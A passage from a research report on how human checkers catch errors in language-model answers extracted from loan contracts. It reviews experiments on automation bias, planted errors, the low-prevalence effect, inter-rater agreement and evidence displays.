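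It is less clear how many more errors people catch with a graph than with the text alone. Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems*, watched 14 practitioners use LinkQ, a system in which a model turns questions into graph searches, and deliberately included questions that the model got wrong. Even experts in knowledge graphs tended to trust wrong results, especially when a diagram of the search matched how they would have searched. Some thought up reasons why a plainly wrong result might be right.

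Lee and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a preliminary study of five graduate students, two in food science and three in computer science. The researchers planted faults in the system and showed the students each answer beside tables of matched names and triples. Some students anchored on the answer they had already read, and some trusted the triples too readily because the triples looked well structured.

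These studies were small and had no comparison group that worked without a graph. In both systems, the answers also came largely from the graph shown to users. A lender's graph should be a more independent check, as long as staff did not build it with the model that produced the answers.

Agrawal (2025), in *Graphing the Truth*, proposes a display that extracts triples from both the source and the answer and colours the answer's claims by how well the source supports them. Agrawal tested the underlying method on 1,600 summaries, using automatic scoring rather than human checkers. The method's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent and on hallucinated summaries) was 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. An earlier graph method had scored 71.5%. Agrawal suspects the new method did badly because it counted every failure to extract a triple as a hallucination.

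No one seems to have run a controlled comparison in which people check the same answers with and without a graph, so the benefit of adding a graph hasn't been measured.

### Judging a displayed answer or extracting blind

OpenSanctions' analysts see the model's answer before they decide, while in blind extraction the person sees it only afterwards. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, a review of methods in medical research, draws the same distinction between two people extracting data independently and one person extracting data that a second person then verifies.

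*Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer*, a review of psychological treatments, used blind extraction with a model as the extra check. Two reviewers extracted the data independently and consulted the output of Claude Sonnet 4.5 only after they had finished, so its mistakes could not influence what they first wrote down.

The best evidence for working independently comes from experiments on typing data from paper forms. In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to enter 30 sheets each by one of three methods. Some typed the data once. Some typed it once and then compared their entries by eye with the original sheets (visual checking). The rest typed everything twice, and the computer flagged mismatches (double entry).

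Visual checking left about 30 times as many errors as double entry (2,958% more) and was not significantly better than typing the data once without checking. Because of these errors, two-thirds of the students who checked by eye got a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a measure of how closely a questionnaire's items are related.

*Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* (Barchard, Freeman and colleagues, 2019) reports a second experiment, in which 412 undergraduates were asked to find and correct errors planted in 20 sheets of data. Double entry was again substantially more accurate than visual checking. It was also substantially more accurate than reading the data aloud, alone or with a partner, but it was slower than reading aloud alone.

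Whenever people using double entry made a mistake, they had made the two entries match each other, sometimes by adding a new error. Barchard and colleagues suggest giving the mismatches to a new person and directing attention to the original sheet. The same mistake could happen with Loan 12 if one answer has 2030 and the other 2031. Whoever resolves the difference has to go back to the agreement and its amendments rather than just pick the likelier date.

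These results may not fully apply to contracts. The students were copying values, and two people rarely make the same copying error, but two readers can misunderstand a clause in the same way, and so can a model. A computer can compare two typed numbers, but someone has to judge whether "may request an extension" and "has an option to extend" mean the same thing.

Blind extraction also depends on the person's accuracy. Suppose someone extracts all 10,000 answers in the running example and gets 10% wrong, independently of the model. Of the model's 500 wrong answers, 450 will then conflict with a correct human answer. Each of the other 50 will be missed only if the person gave the same wrong answer. Blind extraction therefore reveals at least 90% of the model's errors, compared with the 75% we assumed for checking a displayed answer. It also produces 950 disagreements in which the model was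 right and the person wrong, so an adjudicator must resolve at least 1,400 cases.

A person who gets 30% wrong would produce at least 3,200 disagreements. That error rate is plausible. The trial protocol *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* cites a rate of about 30% for one person extracting data from medical papers, although it counts any small discrepancy as an error.

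Blind extraction also includes most of the reverse pass, because someone who has already written down both guarantors will notice that the model named only one.

### How far checkers agree

Whichever method an organisation uses, it can give some of the answers to two checkers and measure how often they agree. Raw agreement is misleading when most answers are correct, because two people who pass almost everything will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

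κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. When two checkers mark answers right or wrong, chance agreement is the probability that both would say "right" plus the probability that both would say "wrong", if each chose at random in their usual proportions.

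In the running example, 5% of the answers are wrong. Two checkers each have a catch rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 10%, and their mistakes are independent. Each flags 13.25% of the answers. They agree on 81.0% of the answers, but chance alone would give 0.1325² + 0.8675² = 77.0%. Kappa is therefore (0.810 − 0.770) / (1 − 0.770), or about 0.17. If 35% of the answers were wrong, they would agree less often, on 75% of answers, but kappa would rise to 0.44. A low kappa can therefore result from rare errors as well as from poor checking.

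Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more checkers. For each answer, it takes the share of pairs of checkers who agree. If two of three checkers say "wrong" and the third disagrees, one of the three pairs agrees, so the answer scores one-third. The average of these scores replaces observed agreement in the formula, and chance agreement comes from how often the whole group uses each label.

Published values differ widely:

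| Project | What people compared | Measure | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues | Answers with articles, some very long | Fleiss | 0.46 |
| Valjakka and colleagues | Answers with short reference answers, then outside sources if needed | Cohen | 0.81 |
| Alansari and colleagues, HalluTruthQA dataset | Answers with reference answers that experts had verified | Cohen | 0.92 |
| Alansari and colleagues, HalluScore dataset | Answers with verified answers and supporting evidence | Cohen | 0.94–0.98 |

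How much the annotators had to search probably explains much of the difference. Chen and colleagues' source texts averaged about 9,300 characters and ran up to 94,000, while the annotators for HalluScore already had the verified answer and the evidence for it. Finer categories also lower agreement. For HalluTruthQA, kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer was hallucinated, 0.86 for the broad type of error and 0.80 for the detailed type. The share of wrong answers and other factors also varied, so the table cannot show how much each factor contributed.

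Checking a contract from scratch resembles Chen and colleagues' task. A graph that gives the clause for each triple should make the check more like the HalluScore task, and so should raise agreement between checkers. But if a triple is wrong and both checkers rely on it, they will agree on a wrong verdict.

Agreement is imperfect evidence even without a shared reference. After two rounds of training, Chen and colleagues' annotators were about 77% accurate individually, and 89% accurate when two of them agreed. If their mistakes had been independent, pairs that agreed would have been right at least 92% of the time (0.77² / (0.77² + 0.23²)). The shortfall suggests that they tended to make mistakes on the same sentences.

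Projects also settle disputes differently. In their first round, Chen and colleagues started with two annotators and added two more if they disagreed. If fewer than three of the four agreed, they added another two. For HalluTruthQA, two research assistants reviewed each item, and a domain expert ruled on anything unclear or disputed. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* describes a similar arrangement for double data entry, in which a third, independent person resolves discrepancies.

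More votes help more when someone has overlooked a line than when checkers disagree about meaning, such as whether a guarantor's promise covers interest as well as the loan itself, because several non-lawyers may share the same misreading. A lender should send disputes about meaning to a lawyer, along with the clause and both checkers' reasons, and add the lawyer's ruling to the instructions so that the next checker decides the same way.

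## How many errors people catch when errors are planted

In ordinary work, nobody knows how many errors a checker has missed. To measure this, researchers plant wrong answers among right ones, ask people to check them all and count how many of the wrong ones they flag. The running example's catch rate of 75% is close to what people achieve when a value has been copied wrongly. They catch a much smaller share of the errors that depend on a definition.

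### Checking values against emissions tables

The experiment closest to the lender's task used company reports. For *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues recruited 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas emissions figures. They found them through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Each screen showed a table from a report and a value taken from it "according to the AI", such as 533 for Scope 3 emissions in 2020, and participants had to decide whether the value was correct. Scope 1 covers a company's own operations, Scope 2 the electricity it buys and Scope 3 other indirect emissions along its supply chain.

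In fact the researchers had written the values by hand, which let them control how many were wrong and in what way. They modeled the errors on ones that language models had made in earlier work on such reports. Experts had already established the correct values.

All participants saw the same ten tables. The first three values were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the other half. The results come from the remaining seven tables, which had four wrong values and three correct ones.

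| Planted error | Share caught | Similar error for Loan 12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altered digits | 82% | Maturity in 2003 instead of 2030 |
| Value from the wrong year or scope | About 77% | The earlier loan's maturity date, taken from a recital |
| Misapplied definition | 31% | A payment date that ignores the definition of "Business Day" |

The 31% is striking because the rules were at the bottom of every screen. For example, a valid figure had to cover the whole company and be an absolute amount in tonnes.

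Participants also flagged correct answers as errors. The value shown for the phone company BlackBerry was right, but 79% of participants flagged it. To see that it was right, they had to know the difference between two ways of measuring Scope 2 emissions.

Across the seven tables, participants judged about two-thirds of the values correctly. Flagging every value would have scored 57%. If there was one error each of wrong year, wrong scope, altered digits and definition, the average catch rate was about 67%. The overall score then implies that participants wrongly flagged roughly 10% of the correct values other than BlackBerry's.

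The catch rate for a whole job therefore depends on its mix of errors. Suppose the lender's checkers catch 79% of the wrongly copied values (the average of 82%, 77% and 77%) and 31% of the misapplied definitions. With 500 wrong answers among 10,000, the results would be:

| Share of errors that involve a definition | Caught | Missed | Residual error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 395 | 105 | 1.05% |
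| 10% | 371 | 129 | 1.3% |
| 25% | 335 | 165 | 1.65% |
| 50% | 275 | 225 | 2.25% |

The 75% in the running example fits a job where about one error in twelve involves a definition. Questions about dates and names might produce that mix, but questions about a borrower's rights probably would not.

Contracts are also harder to check than these tables. Each table fitted on one screen, so participants did not have to search a long document or look for amendments. None of the four planted error types was an omission.

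### Effort, pay and attitudes

Beck and colleagues required half the participants to type in the right value whenever they flagged one as wrong. These participants flagged fewer values than the others, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms.

The effect on overall accuracy is less clear. The text of the 2025 preprint gives 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, but its regression, which adjusts for age, attitudes to AI and other factors, shows no difference. The abstract of the version that Beck and colleagues published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026 gives no accuracy figure and reports only that people made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong values. The two-point gain is therefore doubtful. If it is real, the BlackBerry table may have contributed, because anyone reluctant to flag values would have done better on it.

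Accuracy is a poor measure for the lender, because when 5% of answers are wrong, a checker who accepts everything is right 95% of the time but catches no errors. The rise in missed errors matters more. The lender can try to avoid it by having one group judge the answers and another correct the flagged ones, as Beck and colleagues suggest.

Offering a bonus made no meaningful difference. Half the participants could earn £0.75 on top of the £1.95 for the task if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus may have been too small or too unlikely to matter. People may also have been trying hard already, in which case more money would not have helped them understand Scope 2.

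Whether the first three values were right or wrong also had no clear effect on how well people checked the next seven. This is mildly reassuring, but the task had only ten tables, and a lender's checker may see a hundred correct answers before the next wrong one.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with a less favourable view flagged more of both the correct and the incorrect values, and were more accurate overall. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those who viewed AI favourably. Researchers cannot assign attitudes at random, so some other trait of the sceptics may explain their results.

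In the regression, people who spent longer on the task also missed fewer errors but wrongly flagged more correct values.

### Why people miss errors

One reason is that accepting an answer saves effort. In the emissions task, accepting a value never required typing. For Loan 12, a checker who doubts the maturity date may have to look for an amendment letter, but can move on to the next answer by accepting the date.

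Some errors are more plausible than others. A figure from the wrong year still appears in the table, while one with altered digits may not. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) concludes that fluent wording and citations can hide factual errors from the people who evaluate a model's answers.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an answer without enough scrutiny because a machine produced it. Both can lead a checker to accept a wrong date, so an experiment can separate them only by showing people the same answer and varying whether they are told a person or a machine wrote it.

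Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed each of 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a planted wrong mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI system. A list showed whether each of the exercise's five parts was right or wrong. For some teachers four parts were right, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For others only one part was right, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own marks.

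A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points from the fair mark. When the mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks were on average about 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought the original came from a colleague and 1.6 if they thought it came from an AI. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the AI label added 0.3 points to this gap, an increase of 22%. When the mark was too lenient, the gap was about 1.9 points for the colleague and 1.8 for the AI, and the difference was not statistically significant.

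The AI label had a fairly small effect, and only in one direction. The 1.4-point gap under a colleague's name was much larger than anything the AI label added. Anchoring could explain much of that gap, but some teachers may have disagreed with the fair mark, and no group graded the work without seeing a mark first. For the lender, blind extraction would probably help more than hiding the fact that a model wrote an answer.

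Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the label's effect to how able the teachers thought the AI was. This explanation is uncertain. The teachers rated the AI's ability after marking the work, and on average they rated it as less able than the colleague.

Checkers can also make mistakes because they lack knowledge, which is a separate problem from these biases. Deference to a machine cannot explain the BlackBerry result, since most participants rejected a correct value that they believed an AI had produced. Not understanding the rule probably also explains why many people missed the misapplied definition. Beck and colleagues could not measure how much each cause contributed because no group extracted the values unaided. If lack of knowledge is the main problem, telling checkers to be more careful will do little, but a worked example of the definition might help.

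### Whether expertise helps

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience made a clear difference. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for findings on breast images. Beside each mammogram they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten of these ratings were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

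| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The three groups were almost equally accurate when it was right, so those cases alone would not have shown which radiologists were better at rejecting a wrong suggestion.

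In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos did about as badly, catching 44% of the planted errors with a false alarm rate of 10%. They caught 51% of the false positives, where the system reported something that was absent, and 40% of the false negatives, where it missed something that was there. This gap fits the advice to make a separate pass for omissions.

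The 44% depends on a cut-off. The experts scored how far they agreed with each rating, and a score of 2 or below counted as catching the error. The average score for planted errors was 2.73, so many experts may have had doubts but scored above the cut-off. A randomly chosen planted error would have a lower agreement score than a randomly chosen correct rating 77% of the time. A lender could use such doubts by letting checkers mark an answer as "unsure" and send it to adjudication.

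The experts did not always act on their doubts either. They revised 21% of their own ratings when the system was wrong and almost as many, 17%, when it was right. An organisation that counts only changed answers could miss many problems its checkers noticed.

Physicians were also vulnerable to bad advice in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and the usual medical references. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When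 AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given recommendations with planted errors. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the unaltered group and 76.1% in the planted-error group.

These averages cover all six cases, although only three had bad advice. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the 14-point gap in leading diagnoses implies a gap of about 29 points on the cases with errors. But some of that gap may come from the help that the first group received. Every group had ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether bad advice made physicians worse than they would have been alone. GPT-4o's age matters less than usual here because the researchers chose the errors.

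Digital Health Insights reports another set of experiments, in which doctors overlooked errors in an AI's classification of patients by how sensitive they were to a treatment. In one experiment, the doctors did not notice that the treatment was useless, even though patients recovered just as often without it. Lay people had given very similar results in an earlier study by the same researchers. However, the doctors were judging whether a treatment worked, which is a different skill from checking a statement against a document.

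Professional knowledge and comfort with technology do not necessarily make someone good at checking. In Goulas and colleagues' experiment, the AI label had a clear effect on teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, but no clear effect on older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree or those less confident with technology. Some of these estimates have overlapping uncertainty ranges, so the differences between groups may be partly due to chance.

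No experiment with planted errors seems to have compared lawyers with non-lawyers on contracts. The mammogram results suggest that a lawyer who sees the model's reading of a clause first will still miss some of the model's errors.

### When errors are rare

The rate of planted errors in these experiments was much higher than the 5% in the running example. The tasks also differed in what people could check the answers against.

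| Task | What people could check against | Share of suggestions that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emissions values | The table that contained the value | 57% |
| Marks for student work | The work, with each part already labelled right or wrong | 100% |
| Ratings of teaching videos | The video | About 25% |
| Ratings of mammograms | The image, which the radiologist had to interpret | 30% |
| Diagnoses | A case description and medical references, but no record of the answer | 50% in the group that received errors |

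The emissions and student-mark tasks had a source that showed whether the answer was correct. The videos and mammograms provided evidence but required more judgement. The diagnosis trial tested how far physicians relied on advice, so its results provide little evidence of how well people compare an answer with a text.

The rarity of errors matters because people are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mostly in visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a finding by Wolfe and colleagues that searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the prevalence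 of targets in real cancer screening and baggage checks well below 1%.

Training does not remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport security staff.

When targets are rare, searchers require stronger evidence before they report one. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes how people typically find a smaller share of the targets, raise fewer false alarms and decide more quickly that nothing is there. They also look directly at fewer of the objects in each image.

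A simple model shows what this could do to the lender's check. Suppose each answer gives the checker some level of suspicion, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average is 0 for correct answers and *d* for wrong ones. The checker flags every answer whose level is above a threshold *t*. Then:

catch rate = Φ(*d* − *t*)

false alarm rate = Φ(−*t*)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. A catch rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 10% correspond to *d* = 1.96 and *t* = 1.28. If a long run of correct answers led the checker to raise the threshold to 1.88, with no loss of skill, the results would change as follows:

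| | *t* = 1.28 | *t* = 1.88 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catch rate | 75% | 53% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 3% |
| Wrong answers missed, out of 500 | 125 | 235 |
| Correct answers flagged, out of 9,500 | 950 | 285 |
| Share of flags that are real | 28% | 48% |
| Residual error rate | 1.25% | 2.35% |

The checker would now miss nearly twice as many errors as before, but a manager who looked only at the flags would think the check had improved, because almost half of them now point to real errors. The new threshold is invented for illustration, but the fall in both catch rate and false alarm rate matches the pattern in visual search.

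There appears to be no published test of the low-prevalence effect in people who check language-model output. The effect could be weaker for someone checking a maturity date, who knows which fact to look for, than for a baggage screener, who has to search a cluttered image for objects of many shapes. It may be stronger when the checker is looking for omissions or an unexpected amendment, because that is more like the screener's task. A catch rate from an experiment in which a quarter or more of the answers were wrong probably overstates what people would catch in a job in which 5% are wrong.

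The effect is hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists several remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. The only one that improved detection of rare targets was short bursts of searching in which targets were common and searchers got feedback on their answers. It also increased false alarms.

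The lender can measure its own checkers by planting errors throughout the job, much as Beck and colleagues suggest for future experiments. If it plants 100 errors and the checkers catch 75, the Wilson interval for the catch rate is about 66% to 82%. The planted errors should have the same mix as the model's real ones, including omissions and misapplied definitions, because planting only altered digits would make the checkers look better than they are. They should also be few enough that wrong answers stay rare. Someone has to keep a list of the planted errors and restore the original answers before anyone uses the data.

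## Choosing what evidence to put in front of the checker

In the emissions experiment, each answer fitted on the same screen as the table needed to check it. But a loan agreement can run to a hundred pages, so the lender has to choose what to show the checker beside each answer. It could show the whole agreement, a few passages retrieved by software, text with the important words highlighted, or a model's explanation of why the answer is right or wrong. In experiments, passages, highlights and explanations all saved time, but highlights and explanations also made people miss more errors.

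### The CSIRO experiment

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compared three of these displays on a task much like the lender's. They recruited 162 members of the public in the United States to check answers that a model had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each article had five questions, such as where the study took place and what it found, so each person judged 15 answers, about 30% of which were wrong.

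The researchers randomly assigned 54 people to each display:

- **Full document:** the article as a PDF that people could search.
- **Passages:** the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the question and the answer, according to BM25, a standard search formula.
- **Explanation:** a model's account of why the answer was right or, occasionally, wrong.

People who saw passages or explanations could not open the article. The model's original answers were all correct, so the researchers had it write plausible wrong ones too. For a study in Scotland, for example, it gave the location as Alberta, Canada.

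| Display | Seconds per judgement | Accuracy | Answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full document | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% |
| Passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% |
| Explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% |

The times cover only correct judgements. The explanation group accepted 86.5% of the answers, whereas a perfect checker would have accepted about 70%. A manager who looked only at speed and accuracy would probably still choose the explanations, because the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant.

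Together, accuracy and acceptance reveal the catch rate. Let *w* be the share of answers that are wrong, *k* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate. Then:

accuracy = (1 − *w*)(1 − *f*) + *wk*

acceptance = (1 − *w*)(1 − *f*) + *w*(1 − *k*)

Subtracting acceptance from accuracy leaves *w*(2*k* − 1), so:

catch rate = ½ × [1 + (accuracy − acceptance) / *w*]

For the full document, this gives ½ × [1 + (0.857 − 0.715) / 0.30], or about 74%. The same calculation gives 81% for passages and 41% for explanations. The false alarm rates are about 9% for the full document, 16% for passages and 2% for explanations.

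Irons and colleagues also compared the groups on the wrong answers alone, and their results are consistent with these estimates. The explanation group did significantly worse than both the passages group (by 1.78 standard deviations) and the full-document group (by 1.18). If the share of wrong answers had been 28% or 32%, the estimated catch rates would have changed by only about two points.

Overall accuracy hides the problem because most answers are correct. The explanation group accepted 98% of the correct answers, which largely made up for missing most of the wrong ones. In the running example, where only 5% of the answers are wrong, accuracy would be even more misleading:

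| Display | Accuracy | Errors missed, out of 500 | Correct answers flagged, out of 9,500 | Residual error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full document | 90% | 130 | 855 | 1.3% |
| Passages | 84% | 95 | 1,520 | 1.0% |
| Explanation | 95% | 295 | 190 | 3.0% |

Checkers shown explanations now have the highest accuracy but also miss the most errors. Over 10,000 answers, showing explanations instead of passages would save about 21 hours, but checkers would miss 200 more errors. With passages, someone would have to resolve 1,520 false alarms.

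People in the explanation group did not seem to notice that they were missing more errors. All three groups were about equally confident, and the explanation group rated its display significantly more useful than the full-document group rated its own. The explanation group also trusted the extracted answers more, at 5.4 on a seven-point scale, against 4.1 for the full-document group and 4.3 for the passages group. A lender that chose a display by asking its checkers which they preferred could therefore end up with the worst one.

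Better explanations might have raised the 41%. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but their prompt asked the model to justify the answer, even when it was wrong. Despite this prompt, the model sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong. A stronger model with instructions to look for errors would probably mislead fewer people. The participants also had no professional stake in the data, and lawyers might be more sceptical.

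### Simple and synthesised answers

Irons and colleagues then separated simple answers (the study's location and the technology it used) from synthesised ones, which listed or summarised threats, findings or recommendations. For simple answers, accuracy did not differ significantly between the displays. For synthesised answers, the full-document group was significantly more accurate than the explanation group. It was also more accurate than the passages group, but not significantly so after correction for multiple comparisons.

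The explanation group accepted many more of the synthesised answers than the other groups, and the passages group accepted the fewest. Irons and colleagues suggest that people with passages may have rejected answers they could not fully confirm, which would help explain the high false alarm rate. This analysis was exploratory, but the result is plausible because three paragraphs may not contain everything a summary draws on.

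Loan 12's maturity date is a simple answer, but the conditions for extending the loan require a synthesised one. Retrieved passages are also a poor way to find omissions, at least if the software finds them by searching for words from the answer. If an answer names only one of Loan 12's two guarantors, the search will tend to return paragraphs about that guarantor. Irons and colleagues cite a study by Butcher and colleagues in which people given retrieved passages worked faster than people given the full text, but missed more key information.

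The lender's graph can supply better passages for many facts. Each triple records a clause and its wording, and nobody chose that clause to match the model's answer. For the maturity date, the display should also include the 2027 amendment letter, because clause 7.1 alone would support the outdated answer.

Software can also select passages by testing which sentences the model's answer depends on. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) describes a system that removes sentences from a document and asks the model the same question again, until removing any remaining sentence would change the answer. On legal, police, financial and scientific documents, eight people rated the resulting passages 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.1 for ordinary retrieved passages. When people had no passage or an inadequate one, they often searched by keyword, typically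 making about two searches and skimming 18 matches.

The study measured how useful people found the passages, not how many errors they caught. The method also finds the text that produces the model's answer, which may not be the text that establishes the correct answer. In one of the paper's examples, the question asked for a paper's publication year, and one passage gave the right year but came from a reference to a different paper. If a model took Loan 12's maturity date from the recital about the earlier loan, the checker would see the recital and could notice the mistake, unless the software had removed the words showing that the recital was about another loan.

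### Highlighted text

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested highlighting with 63 university students. Each student judged whether ten worked answers from language models were right, with up to two minutes per answer. The answers came from a pool in which half were wrong. For some students, coloured highlights linked facts in the question to the places where the answer used them.

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
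| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Accuracy on right answers | 79% | 84% |
| Accuracy on wrong answers | 72% | 55% |

Highlights made students faster and more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was right. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlighting would still improve overall accuracy on ordinary data, where most answers are right. In the running example, accuracy would rise from about 78% to 83%, but missed errors would also rise, from about 140 to 225.

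These results may not carry over to contracts. The students checked arithmetic problems and questions about short texts, so they never had to search a long document. Highlighting should help most in long documents, where it could take the checker straight to a passage such as clause 7.1. But the model that wrote the answer also chose the highlights, so if it missed an amendment when answering, it would probably not highlight the amendment either.

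### Evidence and verdicts

Irons and colleagues explain their results with older research on automation. Tools that gather information often improve people's work, whereas tools that recommend a decision can make people less likely to notice errors. A checker who sees clause 7.1 still has to compare it with the answer, but one who sees "the answer is correct because clause 7.1 gives this date" can simply agree, which can easily lead to automation bias.

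*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested this more directly. Ten groups of about 72 people used the web to check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Nine of the groups also saw some of an AI fact-checker's output, such as its search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdict or confidence, and the tenth saw none of it. The main results cover 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only about 60% of the time.

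Showing people search results with quoted evidence, but not the fact-checker's verdict, worked best. When the verdict was right, the evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, they scored 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without help, which was not a significant difference. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 86% when the verdict was right, but made people significantly less accurate than the unaided group when it was wrong. A verdict with no reasoning or confidence score had no significant harmful effect, which suggests that the supporting material made the verdict more persuasive.

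The benefit of evidence disappeared as people gained practice. In a later round, people working without help averaged 82.7% accuracy on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Evidence no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and the full output with verdict and confidence made people less accurate than no help. A lender should therefore test its displays again once its checkers have some experience.

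Explanations may do less harm when the source is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI system's verdicts on eight claims or do more research. Two evidence documents were one click away. One group saw explanations of the verdict, another saw explanations of the system's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a confidence score.

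People accepted 39%, 32% and 36% of the wrong verdicts respectively, and the explanations had no significant effect. This differs from the CSIRO result, perhaps because CSIRO's explanation group could not open the source. But explanations did discourage reading, as participants opened all the evidence 55–57% of the time with an explanation and 83% without one. Skipping evidence could matter more in a contract, where a definition or amendment may be far from the clause that the explanation quotes.

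Making checkers more suspicious of an answer does not necessarily make them edit it more. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that linked each claim in a model's answer to evidence in scientific papers and marked unsupported claims and omissions. The 26 researchers who used it trusted the model less than when they saw ordinary citations, but they did not change its text significantly more. They were short of time, and rewriting was hard work. The study measured how much they edited, so it does not show how many errors they noticed.

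### Arguments for both sides and critiques

The objections to explanations apply mainly to one-sided ones. A model could instead argue both for and against an answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after a discussion with GPT-4o. In some sessions two copies of the model argued opposite sides, and in others one copy argued for a randomly chosen side.

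Final accuracy was 70.1% after a debate and 60.0% after a session with a single adviser. People with mainstream views on COVID-19 switched from a right judgement to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of single-adviser sessions. When the single adviser argued against a right judgement, people of either view kept that judgement only 49% of the time.

Jain and colleagues got a less encouraging result from a debate display that showed one argument for each side. It removed the harm from wrong verdicts but also the benefit from right ones, so people were no more accurate than they would have been unaided. Rahman and colleagues held three rounds and let people ask questions, which may have helped, but their sessions took about 11 minutes each. At that rate, checking the 10,000 answers in the running example would take more than 1,800 hours, so debate could be practical only for a small number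 of disputed answers.

A cheaper option is to show only reasons the answer might be wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which such counter-explanations reduced over-reliance, and proposes showing them when a user's trust is high. However, people may start to reject correct answers. Jain and colleagues cite studies in which explanations contrasting different answers had this effect.

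Critiques that point to specific faults look more promising, because the checker can verify each one. In *FactReview* (2026), ten postgraduate students with reviewing experience looked for problems in research papers. Working alone, they found 5.6 known issues per paper in 95.6 minutes. With Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, they found 7.1 in 33.7 minutes, and with a system that checks a paper's claims against evidence, they found 9.4 in 24.8 minutes. The gain is large, but finding weaknesses in a paper is different from checking a date in a contract. The figures also don't show how often reviewers accepted a false criticism.

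Critiques often miss omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes another study, in which models working alone caught inserted errors six to seven times as often as missing items, and attributes this to a reviewer being able to ask only about items it can name. A lender that uses critiques still needs someone to make the reverse pass.

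### Matching the display to the answer

None of these experiments used contracts, so any rule for the lender involves some guesswork. The evidence favours showing checkers passages for single values and the whole document for answers the model assembled from several places. Checkers should record their own judgement before they see a model's verdict or critique. A label such as "matches the graph" may influence them in the same way as a verdict, so showing the clause behind the triple is safer.

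| Type of answer | Example from Loan 12 | What to show |
| --- | --- | --- |
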